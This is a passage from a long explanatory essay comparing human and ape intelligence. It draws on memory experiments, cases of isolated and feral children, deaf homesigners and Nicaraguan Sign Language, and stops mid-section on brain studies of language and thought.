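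One chimpanzee, Masindi, passed the version with the physical connection after 324 trials, while the bonobos failed their arbitrary task after 2,400. However, two other chimpanzees completed 300 trials of the same version without passing, and no chimpanzee completed the other version. One animal's success is therefore weak evidence that physical meaning helps apes. The people had only 12 test trials each, so their scores do not show that children learn as slowly as chimpanzees. Reindl and colleagues agree that a large gap remains, but think earlier experiments exaggerated it.

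### Do chimpanzees have better short-term memory?

In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) tested how well three chimpanzee mothers and their offspring memorised the positions of numerals on a touchscreen. They concluded that young chimpanzees had better working memory for numerals than human adults, which seems to contradict the second prediction altogether.

Society for Science's *Primate memory showdown* reports that a young chimpanzee called Ayumu and a group of university students were both right about 80% of the time when five numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, the students' accuracy fell to about 40%, while Ayumu's was still nearly 80%. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa speculated that humans had lost some of this quick memory in an evolutionary trade-off with abilities such as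 language.

But the chimpanzees had far more practice. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, they did 50 trials a session, four times a week, for a year, or roughly 10,000 trials. Collins's *Humans 1, Chimps 0* quotes a letter in which the psychologists Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson pointed out that the people had not practised at all. When two university students did practise, they substantially outperformed Ayumu. People can therefore do at least as well as chimpanzees, so there is no lost ability for a trade-off to explain.

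The experiment still gives some support to the view that the difference is modest. On this task, at least, it is far smaller than a factor of fifty. As a group, the trained chimpanzees were generally within the human range with five numerals and fell behind only with six. If humans had somewhat more memory of the same kind, we would expect a gap to appear only as the task got harder.

### How could a small increase produce a new ability?

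The third prediction is meant to answer the objection that such a gap seems too small to explain spaceflight. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, Cantlon agrees with Darwin that humans and other primates differ in degree, but adds that these differences "lead to differences in the kind".

She and Piantadosi demonstrate this with a computer model that searches for the shortest rule that produces a string of letters. It builds rules from operations such as *pair*, which joins two things, and *repeat*. For the string abbabbabb, the model can pair b with b, pair a with the result to make abb, and repeat that three times.

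The calculation is easy to do by hand if we count each operation, letter and number as one symbol. The rule for abbabbabb contains *repeat*, *pair*, a, *pair*, b, b and 3, which makes seven symbols, while the string has nine letters. Because the rule is shorter than the string, the learner has found a pattern. The table shows the results for other strings when *pair* and *repeat* are the only operations.

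| String | Letters | Symbols in the shortest rule | Is the rule shorter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 3 | 3 | No |
| aaaa | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| abab | 4 | 5 | No |
| ababab | 6 | 5 | Yes |
| abbabb | 6 | 7 | No |
| abbabbabb | 9 | 7 | Yes |

Any rule needs at least three symbols, one for an operation and two for the things it applies to. A rule for a string of three letters therefore can't be shorter than the string, and a learner that can hold only three letters can do no better than memorise them. With four letters, a rule is shorter only if all the letters are the same. The exact threshold depends on which operations are available. Cantlon and Piantadosi's model has several more operations, and it began to find patterns once it could use more than about four or five items.

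A learner that can hold nine letters sees abbabbabb, and can find the rule "repeat abb" and continue the string forever. A learner that can hold only six sees abbabb, for which a rule would be longer than the string, so it remembers the six letters and has no way to predict the next one. In this example, 50% more memory is enough for a learner to find the rule.

The paper connects this with how children develop. Analogies and many rules of grammar involve at least four items, and children begin to handle such rules between the ages of three and five, as their capacity grows. In one study, children got better with age at understanding that other people can have false beliefs, and tests of how many relations a child could handle at once accounted for 80% of that improvement over those ages. But children's language also improves quickly at that age, so language could be part of the reason.

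The model shows that a small increase in memory can make a large difference, but not that a memory threshold separates humans from apes. Baboons can repeat sequences of four taps and chimpanzees can remember five numerals, so both are near or past the point where the model begins to find patterns. Cantlon and Piantadosi would need to show that apes fall below that point when they have to compare items and not just remember them.

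They also cite a result from computer science. A computer whose memory grows too slowly with the length of its input can recognise only the simplest kinds of pattern, while one with more memory can recognise other kinds too. Adding a second memory tape, by contrast, does not change what a computer can compute in principle. The comparison with brains is loose, because the theorem is about how memory grows as inputs get longer without limit, whereas human and ape brains both have a fixed size. Strictly speaking, both therefore belong with the computers that can recognise only the simplest patterns.

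### Is there a matching difference in the brain?

If humans evolved a larger capacity within a few million years, something in the brain must have changed. Cantlon and Piantadosi think it was the number and density of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They draw on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's work on neuron counts as a guide to cognitive ability. A species' number of cortical neurons depends on how many founder cells the embryo has and how long those cells produce neurons, which is longer in humans than in other primates. A change in timing could therefore have increased capacity without creating new circuits.

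Neuron density could also explain why ravens and crows do so well on tests. Their brains are small, but Cantlon and Piantadosi report that the neurons are packed about as densely as in primate brains.

Studies of self-control have also compared species. In one task, an animal gets used to making one response and then has to switch to another, and researchers measure how long it takes to adapt. Apes, elephants and dolphins did best on tests of this kind, while marmosets and rats did worst. Mammals and birds with large brains for their body size are also more likely to survive in unfamiliar environments.

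These results count against Macphail's null hypothesis, because it would be odd for unrelated contextual variables to follow brain size so closely. They are weaker evidence about what makes humans special. Elephants and dolphins have large brains and good self-control, but they have not developed anything like human technology. Children surpass other primates in self-control from about the age of two or three, but they are already talking by then, so language could explain the difference.

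Cantlon and Piantadosi write that evolution "doubled" human information processing capacity. They give no calculation for this figure, and it is hard to compare with their figure of 50 times for picture memory. But it is close to Skalse's illustration that humans might be 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. The disagreement may therefore be less about the size of the increase than about its effects. Skalse thinks that a modest increase cannot explain human achievements without a separate gift for language, while Cantlon and Piantadosi think that the increase made language possible.

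### Could language explain the extra capacity?

Language also makes memory more efficient. Someone who knows the word "aunt" can use it without thinking through the family relationships that define it, which leaves more memory for other things. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept this and describe a cycle in which greater capacity helps people learn words and words then increase their capacity. Chimpanzees that learn symbols for "same" and "different" benefit in a similar way, so the effect does not require a human brain. If language increases capacity, we cannot tell how much of the gap between humans and animals on any test existed before language.

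Some of the evidence is hard to explain by language alone. People learned to tell apart sequences of unfamiliar birdsong syllables in 6 to 8 trials per sequence, while finches needed 300 to 800 and were still less accurate. The tapping task does not depend on words either. But the people in these experiments had used language all their lives and could have described the sounds or locations to themselves.

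The people had also grown up with pictures, games, music and, in most cases, school. The animals had mostly grown up in captivity and had to work out from rewards alone what the experimenter wanted. Ghirlanda and colleagues reply that animals usually get hundreds or thousands of practice trials with the equipment before an experiment starts, and that instructions to people rarely give away the answer. This answers the objection that the equipment was unfamiliar to the animals, but not the objection that people have spent a lifetime learning that the order of things often matters. The children's scores in Reindl's experiment suggest that this background is important.

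Testing young children, who have had less time to learn from their culture, does not solve the problem. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite the psychologist David Premack's view that an ape can do anything a child can until the child is about three. They think the child then pulls ahead because its general capacity grows, but on the language account it does so because it has begun to speak in sentences. Since capacity and language grow together in nearly every child, the best way to separate their effects is to study people who grew up without language.

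## What do children raised in isolation show?

Children who grew up in the wild, or locked away from other people, are the best-known examples of humans without language. Skalse wrote that such "feral" humans were not obviously much better than animals at solving problems. But these cases can show how intelligent people are without language only if the child was born with a healthy brain, had no spoken or signed language, and had enough food, safety and stimulation for its mind to develop normally in other ways. Before teaching began, somebody must also have measured how well the child solved problems, preferably with tasks that animals have also done.

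None of the well-known cases meets all these conditions, and the most famous ones meet hardly any.

### Victor, Kamala and Genie

In June 1799, hunters in southern France captured a boy who had lived wild for years and could not speak. The physician Jean Itard took charge of him, named him Victor, and taught him intensively for five years before giving up, feeling that he had failed. According to *Victor (Wild Boy of Aveyron)*, Victor never got beyond very basic life skills and never learned to speak. He did learn to say *lait* (milk), but he used it for everything, mostly to show that he was pleased.

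In one exercise, Itard laid objects beside drawings of them, then handed the objects to Victor to put back. After a few failures, Victor matched each object to its drawing by comparing the two, without relying on memory. Itard then wrote each object's name above its drawing and erased the drawing, a method that worked easily with deaf pupils. Victor could not make the step from drawings to written names. Nobody gave an animal the same exercises, so we can't tell whether he would have done better than an ape. Nobody knows whether he was healthy at birth, either. The psychiatrist Philippe Pinel examined him and thought he had an incurable mental disability, which might also have been why his family abandoned him.

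The story of Amala and Kamala is worse evidence, because much of it is probably invented. Joseph Singh, who ran an orphanage in Bengal, claimed to have rescued the two girls from a wolves' den in 1920. He said that they walked on all fours, ate raw meat and howled at night. Amala died within a year, while Kamala lived until 1929 and learned a few words. Singh was the only witness to most of this, and he had earlier said that a man living in the jungle gave him the girls.

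The French surgeon Serge Aroles later searched the archives and concluded that the wolf story was a hoax. Singh had written his supposed daily diary after 1935, when both girls were dead. The photographs of girls on all fours dated from 1937 and showed two other children. Aroles also concluded that Kamala had Rett syndrome, a disorder of brain development. If so, her behaviour is not evidence of how a healthy child would develop without language.

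Genie's isolation is much better documented. She was 13 when the authorities in California found her in 1970, after she had spent most of her life confined to one room. The linguist Susan Curtiss, who worked with her for years, found that she learned many words and could combine them to express meaning, but never mastered most of English grammar. She also did very well on some nonverbal tests, such as recognising a face from an incomplete picture.

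Researchers estimated that at 14 Genie had a mental age of between five and eight, meaning that she performed like an average child of that age. She was far behind other teenagers but probably ahead of apes, which Premack thought keep up with children only until the age of about three. The comparison is rough, because a mental age averages over many tasks and Genie had already had some teaching. Still, it counts against the claim that people without a full language perform no better than animals.

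Genie had also suffered severe abuse and had very little to occupy her mind for 13 years, which could have held back her development even if she had had a language. Skalse raised this problem himself when he mentioned Genie to a reader who had asked for evidence about humans without language. *Revisiting the Case for 'Feral' Humans* similarly concludes that descriptions of feral children are usually too poor to show what caused their problems with language.

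### Why did Isabelle recover when Anna did not?

Some isolated children did far better. In *Final Note on a Case of Extreme Isolation*, the sociologist Kingsley Davis (1947) compared two American girls he called Anna and Isabelle. Their families had hidden them because their mothers were unmarried. Both girls were found in 1938, Anna at nearly six and Isabelle at about six and a half.

When Anna was found, she had spent most of her life alone in an attic-like room, living on little except cow's milk. She could not walk, talk or feed herself. Two years later, she scored at the level of a 19-month-old. She later learned to run, wash her hands and speak mainly in phrases, but when she died at ten, her mental level was about two and a half years.

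Isabelle had lived in a dark room with her mother, who was deaf and did not speak. The two communicated by gesture. When specialists first tested Isabelle, she too scored at the level of a 19-month-old, and most people who saw her thought she could not be educated. The speech specialist Marie Mason and others trained her anyway, starting with pantomime.

Isabelle made her first attempt at a vocal sound after a week. A little over two months later, she was putting sentences together. After another nine months, she could read words and sentences, write well, add up to ten and retell a story. Seven months after that, she knew between 1,500 and 2,000 words and was asking complicated questions. Davis estimated that she had covered in two years what normally takes six, and had reached a normal level by the age of eight and a half.

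She may not have recovered completely. Davis reports that her IQ tripled in a year and a half. At the time, psychologists calculated a child's IQ by dividing mental age by actual age and multiplying by 100. A mental age of 19 months at six and a half gives an IQ of about 24, and three times that is about 73, still well below average. By the age of 14 she had finished the sixth grade, in a class of younger children. But even if she never fully caught up, her first test was a very poor guide to what she could learn.

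Davis suspected that Anna had been disabled from birth. Psychologists measured her mother's IQ at 50 in adulthood, although this doesn't establish what Anna inherited. Isabelle also had advantages that Anna lacked, including a companion, a way of communicating and expert teaching. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from the girls' brains and how much from how other people treated them.

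Of these children, Isabelle comes closest to showing the effect of lacking only language, because she had company but no speech. But her gestures may have given her something like a simple language, and she was also malnourished and had seen almost nothing of the world. Deaf people who grew up in caring families but without a language make a better comparison, because far less was missing from their lives.

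### How far did the Czech twins catch up?

Identical twin boys in Czechoslovakia are an even clearer case of recovery. They had developed normally in a children's home until they were 11 months old. When they were about 18 months old, their stepmother began keeping them in an unheated closet or locked in the cellar, and this went on for five and a half years. They were often hungry, and both parents beat them. The other children in the house were not allowed to talk to them.

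In *Severe Deprivation in Twins*, Koluchova (1972) describes examining the boys after the authorities removed them in December 1967. They were seven years and three months old but had a mental age of about three. They used gestures with each other and could repeat only two or three words at a time. They seemed to understand some questions they could not answer, so they had a little language.

The twins also did not understand that pictures represent things. Koluchova had to start with pictures of the same size and colour as the real objects, and compare each picture with its object many times before the twins understood the connection. Many nonverbal tests use pictures, and an isolated child who has never learned what pictures are for will fail those tests however well the child can reason. Macphail made the same kind of objection to tests on animals.

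The twins' mental age rose by three years in the 15 months from June 1968 to September 1969, by which time they were living with a foster mother and her sister. The table shows their later IQ scores, on a scale where 100 is average.

| Age | Twin P., verbal | Twin P., nonverbal | Twin J., verbal | Twin J., nonverbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years 4 months | 80 | 83 | 69 | 80 |
| 9 | 84 | 83 | 75 | 76 |
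| 10 | 97 | 85 | 94 | 86 |
| 11 | 97 | 93 | 96 | 90 |

*Koluchova's twins* (1976), an editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that both twins had an IQ of 100 by age 14. The recovery seems to have lasted. *Jarmila Koluchová* (Plháková, 2022), an obituary of the psychologist, reports that each twin has a stable family, with children and grandchildren.

The twins' verbal scores rose by 17 and 27 points in less than three years, while their nonverbal scores rose by ten. Just over a year after their rescue, therefore, the boys' nonverbal scores were much closer to normal than one twin's verbal score. But by then they had had a year of conversation and care, so we don't know how well they would have reasoned without them.

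Koluchova thought having each other had helped the twins endure their isolation. The editorial also suggests that their reasonable early care may have protected them. It may also have helped that they were younger than Victor or Genie when their isolation ended. With so few children, and so many differences between them, we can't say which of these mattered most.

### What does neglect do when children can hear language?

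Only one randomised trial has compared foster care with care in an institution. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2000 with 136 children in Romanian institutions, who were 22 months old on average. Researchers recruited and paid foster families, then placed half of the children with them. The rest continued to receive the usual care, which generally meant staying longer in an institution. Because the children were assigned at random, any large difference between the groups is likely to come from the care they received.

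Humphreys, King and colleagues tested 95 of the children at age 18, along with 40 young people from the community who had never lived in an institution (*Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, 2022). The table shows each group's average scores.

| Test | Usual care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall IQ | 65 | 73 | 95 |
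| Verbal comprehension | 66 | 76 | 95 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 71 | 77 | 96 |
| Working memory | 74 | 82 | 97 |
| Processing speed | 72 | 79 | 96 |

Foster care raised IQ by about nine points, and the benefit remained about 14 years after the researchers handed the programme over to local authorities. Foster care clearly improved verbal comprehension and processing speed, but the differences in perceptual reasoning and working memory could have been due to chance. About half of the gain in IQ was associated with better caregiving in early childhood.

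The gap between both groups and the community children is much larger, but harder to interpret because nobody randomly assigned children to enter an institution. Humphreys and colleagues note that the groups may also have differed in nutrition and in their mothers' care during pregnancy.

These children had heard Romanian all their lives, so the trial measured the effects of neglect, not of lacking a language. The young people who had received the usual care scored 25 points below the community group in perceptual reasoning and 29 points below it in verbal comprehension. If children who can hear and speak a language may still fall this far behind on nonverbal problems, a low score in a child like Genie cannot show what the lack of language did to her.

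Hare and colleagues studied the children's everyday life skills at 18 and found that severe early deprivation had a lasting effect, according to PsyPost's *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later*. Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *The Bucharest Early Intervention Project*, lists another round of tests at age 21.

### Does equal performance mean equal intelligence?

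Two minds can perform equally well before training and still differ greatly in what they can learn. Finding a healthy child without language who solved problems no better than a chimpanzee therefore would not show that humans and chimpanzees have about the same innate intelligence and that language accounts for the rest of the difference.

Two minds can get the same test score before training and still differ in how much they gain from training. Let a test score be *b* + *rt*, where *b* is the score without training, *t* is the amount of training and *r* is the gain from each unit of training. If a child and an ape both have a *b* of 10, but *r* is 5 for the child and 1 for the ape, both score 10 with no training. After ten units, the child scores 60 and the ape 20. Anna and Isabelle had the same mental age when psychologists first tested them, and Isabelle went on to learn far more, although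 she also had better teaching.

Comparing an isolated child with a wild chimpanzee is also unfair because the chimpanzee grows up with its mother and learns what chimpanzees normally learn, while the child misses nearly everything that children normally get. It would be fairer to compare an isolated child with an isolated ape, or a child and an ape both raised in a human family.

The psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg tried the second of these comparisons in 1931. They took in Gua, a chimpanzee aged seven and a half months, and raised her with their ten-month-old son, Donald. For nine months they treated the two alike and tested them constantly on abilities including memory, problem solving and understanding of language. *The Ape and the Child* (Kellogg and Kellogg, 1933) calls the project a study of environmental influence on early behaviour.

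Smithsonian Magazine reports that Gua did better than Donald on these tests for a while. According to the course text *Animal & Human Language*, the two at first scored the same on problem solving and mental ability, but Donald then overtook her. Gua's early success may only mean that chimpanzees mature faster than children. Donald's later lead is more important because he and Gua were being raised in much the same way.

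The Kelloggs ended their experiment when Donald was about 19 months old, before most children speak in sentences. Fluent speech therefore doesn't easily explain his lead, though he was already learning to understand words. The experiment also involved only one child and one ape, and the experimenters were the child's parents.

A summary in *Time*'s Science section said that Gua behaved like a human child except where the structure of her body and brain prevented it. York University's *Psychology 1010N* mentions that Keith and Catherine Hayes raised another chimpanzee, Viki, in their home in the late 1940s. Neither ape learned to speak in sentences, but Isabelle was doing so within about three months of starting her training.

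Human company and teaching are therefore not enough to make a chimpanzee develop like a child, so some of the difference must be inborn. Apes that grow up with people may gain some skills, as Tomasello and Call noted, but they gain far fewer than children do. The inborn difference could be faster learning in general or a special ability to learn language. Isabelle's recovery fits both explanations, because she learned to speak before she learned to read and add.

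## What do deaf people who grew up without a language show?

*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) reports that 90–95% of deaf children have hearing parents who know no sign language. Few of those parents ever sign fluently. If such a child cannot hear speech and never meets other signers, the child has no language to learn. But the child may still have a family, friends, enough to eat and things to do, which Genie and the Czech twins lacked. Many deaf people in Nicaragua reach adulthood without a language because their families are poor or live far from a special school.

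Deaf people who grew up without a language have sometimes lacked other things too. *From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* describes Julio, a deaf Nicaraguan boy whose family, apart from his grandmother, did not engage with him much. Most homesigners have also had little schooling, so the better studies also include hearing people who did not go to school.

### How much of a language is homesign?

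Deaf people without a language still communicate, using gestures they invent themselves, known as homesign. Coppola (2020) defines homesigners as deaf people who have not acquired a spoken language, have had too little contact with a deaf community to learn a sign language, and communicate mainly with these gestures.

Homesigners point at people and things, act out events and combine these gestures into sentences. In *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (2013), Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues showed short videos to five homesigning children in Istanbul, who were four or five years old on average. To describe a box moving onto a bus, one child pointed at the box, traced its movement and then pointed at the bus. The children's sentences averaged 2.6 gestures, compared with 2.9 words for somewhat younger hearing children. Gagne and Coppola report that adult homesigners' gesture systems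 can also have regular sentence structure and a way of marking the subject.

Some other features of language are rare in homesign. Only 3% of the homesigning children's sentences conveyed where one object ended up in relation to another, compared with 28% of the hearing children's. *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that homesigners can show how something moves, for example by wiggling their fingers for fluttering snow, or show its path. But they rarely join the two gestures in a longer string, whereas children learning an established sign language do.

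Homesigners also have nobody who fully shares their system, since their hearing relatives use the gestures only with them. Homesign is therefore less than a full language, but it has some of the combinatorial structure that matters to the language account, so a homesigner's success at a task does not show that people could do it with no language at all.

### How did deaf children in Nicaragua create a new language?

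Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. A school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf students and grew after 1979, when it became more accessible to the public. A vocational school for adolescents opened later. By 1983, the schools had more than 400 deaf students, according to *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages*.

The teachers used lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish, which did not work. But the children began to develop a shared language while playing in the schoolyard (Begby, 2023, *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects?*). The first group had started out as homesigners. Younger children then learned the new language from them and made it more complex. Linguists estimate that Nicaraguan Sign Language emerged over about 10 to 15 years.

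Some parts of the language took longer to develop. Researchers at Columbia University found that number signs varied a lot before 1990. Signers typically held up six fingers for six and signed ten twice for twenty. In the early 1990s, they settled on quicker, one-handed signs in which the number of fingers held up no longer matched the number meant. Signs for mental states such as knowing and believing also came late.

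Gentner and colleagues suspect that words for fixed spatial relations, such as "in" and "under", are hard to invent too. Spoken languages often develop such words slowly from other words. The Swahili word *mbele*, for example, first meant "breast", then the front of something, then "in front of", and finally "before" in time.

The Nicaraguan children had no sign language to copy, so children can create combinatorial structure without a model. But a child alone creates only some of the structure of a full language, and the rest required a community and successive groups of learners. Children's ability to create this structure could come from an inborn capacity for grammar, as Chomsky would expect, or from a more general human ability to find patterns and extend them.

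The older signers mostly did not pick up the later innovations. Researchers can therefore compare adults who learned a less developed version of the language with adults from the same country who learned a more developed one, and see whether their thinking differs.

### Can people count without number words?

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 20 to 29, all of whom had jobs and handled money. For comparison, the researchers also tested four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language.

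In one task, people saw a card with up to 20 objects and reported how many there were. The homesigners made no mistakes with one, two or three objects. With more than three, they usually came close but held up exactly the right number of fingers in only 44% of trials, even with as much time as they wanted. Both comparison groups did well because they could count.

When the card appeared for only a second or two, too briefly for anyone to count, the homesigners were right 31% of the time with larger sets and the hearing group 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The homesigners seem to estimate about as well as other people, but gain much less from having more time.

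The homesigners also understood that a set has an exact number. An experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then stirred the objects, left them alone, or changed how many there were. The homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time when the number had not changed, and never when it had.

The homesigners lacked a reliable way to find the number of items in a set. In six tasks that involved matching the size of a set, they were right in 33% of trials with more than three items, compared with 91% for the hearing group and 94% for the signers. When they could see the objects, they sometimes matched a finger to each one, which kept their errors small. But none of them used fingers to keep track when the experimenter knocked on their fist several times, even though it would have helped most then.

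Homesigners' difficulty with exact numbers does not seem to come from a general lack of grammar. Spaepen (2013) reports that they use number gestures like words in a sentence, as in "four sheep go", although the numbers are only approximate above four. People with a full language can have the same difficulty. The Pirahã of the Brazilian Amazon have no words for exact numbers, and they scored similarly to the homesigners on the matching tasks.

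The Pirahã have a language but little need to count, while homesigners live among people who count every day. Neither group has learned a list of counting words, which is probably a large part of why both struggle with exact numbers. Spaepen and colleagues add that a tally system, written numerals or an abacus might serve the same purpose as counting words.

If so, the homesigners lack a cultural invention that people usually pass on through language. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, argue that much of the value of language comes from such inventions. Nearly everyone can learn number words, though very few people could invent them. On this point, the language account and the culture account are hard to tell apart.

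### Do homesigners understand that other people can be wrong?

Children usually begin to pass false-belief tests at about age four. In a typical test, two boys put a toy under a bed, one leaves, and the other moves the toy. A child who understands false beliefs will expect the boy who left to look under the bed when he returns.

In *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, Pyers and Senghas (2009) gave a picture version of this test to eight signers from the first Nicaraguan cohort and ten from the second. The first cohort were adults, but they used few signs for mental states and did worse than the younger signers. Over the next two years, some signers learned more of these signs, and their scores improved. Pyers and Senghas concluded that such words are necessary for understanding false beliefs, and that even 25 years of social experience cannot replace them.

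Improvement in the same people is better evidence than a difference between cohorts, because the cohorts may have differed in other ways. But later results were less clear. Gagne and Coppola tested six first-cohort signers. Five of them had done the same kind of task ten years earlier, and those five had not improved.

Gagne and Coppola also tested four homesigners and eight hearing adults with little or no schooling. They used tests that Pyers had developed, which need almost no language. In one, participants chose the best of three plates of cookies and found that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. They then predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. In another, they found that a matchbox contained a key, and predicted whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or with a lock.

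The researchers also included a "false photograph" test, which involves an outdated picture instead of an outdated belief. They photographed a toy duck on a chair, replaced the duck with a truck, and asked what the photograph would show. The table shows how many people passed each test.

| Test | Homesigners | First-cohort signers | Hearing adults with little or no schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| False photograph | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
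| Fake cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in a matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners also did about as well as the others at judging how an object looked from the experimenter's side of the table. Their wrong answers always matched what they themselves now knew, so they had not forgotten the trick. They may have assumed that the newcomer knew it too. Gagne and Coppola point out that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, and may expect the same of hearing experimenters.

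The sample is also very small. Four of the twelve adults, homesigners and hearing people combined, passed the cookie test, and all four were hearing. If being a homesigner made no difference, this result would occur by chance about 14% of the time (70 of the 495 possible combinations).

Begby thinks the hearing adults' results cast doubt on the whole experiment. These adults had spoken Spanish all their lives and managed ordinary households and jobs, but half of them failed a test of something preschool children are supposed to understand. The results also surprised Gagne and Coppola, who suggested that these adults mostly deal with familiar people who fill in the gaps, and noted that even educated adults do not always pass such tests. If they are right, passing requires more than language, and a homesigner's failure does not show that a lack of language caused it.

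Larger studies broadly support Gagne and Coppola's findings, with some complications. In *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018) tested 35 deaf people in Peru aged 6 to 22, whose language experience ranged from none to 16 years. Thirty-four passed the false-photograph test, but only seven passed the cookie test and eleven the matchbox test. Older participants with more language experience were more likely to pass the cookie test, but language experience did not predict success on the matchbox test.

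In *Signposts to Development: Theory of Mind in Deaf Children*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal compared deaf children who had signed from birth with deaf children of hearing parents who learned to sign later. The late signers did worse, even after the researchers allowed for grammar, spatial ability and executive function (the ability to control one's attention and actions). Deafness itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause.

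The late signers' failures are harder to interpret. Begby argues that people who could not understand other minds would have serious trouble in everyday life, and homesigners do not. They get a person's attention before gesturing, and repeat or change a gesture if the person has not understood. The tests may show that language helps people reason explicitly about beliefs, but they do not show that homesigners are unaware that others have minds.

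### Does language help with spatial problems?

In *Evidence from an emerging sign language reveals that language supports spatial cognition*, Pyers, Shusterman and colleagues (2010) tested how well the same two Nicaraguan cohorts could find a location, in one task after the experimenters had disoriented them and in the other after the whole layout had rotated. The second cohort did better on both tasks. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers Find Language Helps People Solve Spatial Problems* (2010), the second cohort performed as well as average college undergraduates, while the first did worse than the undergraduates but better than children.

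Signers who consistently marked left and right did better after being disoriented, while those who specified which object served as the reference point did better when the layout rotated. This is only a correlation, but a general difference between the cohorts, such as better schooling, would not easily explain it.

Gentner and colleagues tested children with even less language. They gave 13 Turkish homesigners and 13 hearing children two identical boxes, each with three shelves and a card on every shelf. One card in each box had a star on its back. The experimenter showed the child the starred card in the first box, and the child had to find the card in the same position in the second. In some trials, the patterns on the cards tempted children to choose the wrong shelf. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

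| Measure | Homesigners | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the card, plain cards | 45 | 74 |
| Finding the card, misleading patterns | 42 | 54 |
| Remembering its place in the first box | 64 | 87 |
| Finding the card after remembering correctly | 46 | 67 |

With three shelves, guessing would give 33% correct, so these scores suggest that the homesigners knew where the plain card was about 18% of the time and the hearing children about 61%. But three homesigners got at least five of the six plain-card trials right, compared with five hearing children, so some children did well without spatial words.

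The two groups had the same average score on a nonverbal test of mentally fitting shapes together, so the homesigners were not worse at everything. In earlier experiments, hearing preschoolers did better on the shelf task when the experimenter said "top", "middle" or "bottom", which makes it more likely that spatial words themselves help. Still, Gentner and colleagues acknowledge that the deaf children had missed many other chances to learn, and do not claim to have proved the cause.

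### How much intelligence remains without a full language?

The four adults in the number study did as well as their hearing siblings and friends at rotating objects in their minds. All four recognised notes and coins and could compare their values, and three scored above chance on every money task. In one task, they had to decide whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more or less than a 100-unit note.

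People who learn their first language late can also do well on intelligence tests. Two deaf children who began learning American Sign Language years later than usual had at least average intelligence, even though they were still combining signs much as two-year-olds combine words. But researchers often exclude deaf children whose intelligence is outside the normal range, as Begby points out, so normal scores in such studies cannot show that lacking a language never lowers intelligence.

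In Gentner's shape test, the homesigners matched the hearing children's scores but were eight months older on average, so growing up without a language may have left them slightly behind for their age. The age gap is hard to interpret, though, because the researchers had picked the hearing children for their similar scores.

Learning a language late can affect executive function as well as thinking about number, space and beliefs. Science News Explores' *Early intro to sign language has lasting benefits* reports on a test of executive function in which people connect dots. Children who had signed from birth finished about 17 seconds faster than late signers, and in similar tests of 40 adults the difference was 23 seconds.

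Lacking a full language therefore seems to do harm, some of it lasting. But the evidence does not suggest that it leaves people at the level of an ape. Nobody has given homesigners and apes the same tests, but adult homesigners earn a living, use money and invent a structured way of communicating without being taught. By comparison, the home-raised chimpanzees Gua and Viki never learned to speak in sentences.

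This counts against Skalse's suggestion that humans without language may be little better than animals at solving problems, and fits the capacity account. But Skalse could reply that homesigners have some language, and that their abilities come partly from the inborn gift for combining signs that he thinks only humans have.

He could also point out that homesigners benefit from other people's language. The money and tools they use and the jobs they do were designed by hearing people. Even their use of fingers for numbers may come partly from living among hearing people, because the Pirahã do not use their fingers that way. We would learn more from a whole community without a language, but the children in Managua suggest that such a community would soon develop one.

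## Do adults need language in order to think?

Brain damage, such as from a stroke, can leave an adult with aphasia, a difficulty in producing or understanding language. Unlike homesigners, people with aphasia grew up with a full language and learned whatever it helped them to learn. If they can still reason well, then adults don't need language while they think, although they may have needed it earlier to develop the ability.

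Views differ on how much thought depends on language. The strongest view is that language is the medium of thought, so people reason in words and grammar and could not reason without them. Watumull takes a view of this kind in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language "creates" thoughts rather than expressing them. A more modest view is that people can think without language but think better with it as a tool. A third view is that language only conveys thoughts from one person to another.

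Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue that people use language mainly to communicate their thoughts. Part of their case is that languages seem designed for listeners. For example, sentences are easier to process when related words are close together. In "Alfred said that Zoe gave pizza to monkeys who wanted bananas", the distances between related words add up to 13 in English word order and 15 in Japanese word order, compared with 20 and 22 in two orders that few languages use. Many words are also ambiguous, which saves effort when a listener can work out the meaning from context. Thoughts, however, do not seem ambiguous to the person thinking them.

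This counts against the idea that people think in language, but a system that evolved for conversation could still be useful for thinking. Better evidence comes from brain scans and from people with aphasia. If people think in language, the brain areas that handle language should be active when they reason, and people who lose language should lose some kinds of reasoning too.

### What do the language areas do while people reason?

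Researchers first have to find each person's language areas, because their exact location varies. A volunteer reads sentences and then strings of made-up words, such as "blunker" and "stowlaf", while a scanner tracks blood oxygen, a sign of brain activity. The areas that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, which is mostly in the left side of the brain. They respond to speech, writing and signing, and are also active when people produce language. Researchers then check whether the same areas become active during other tasks.

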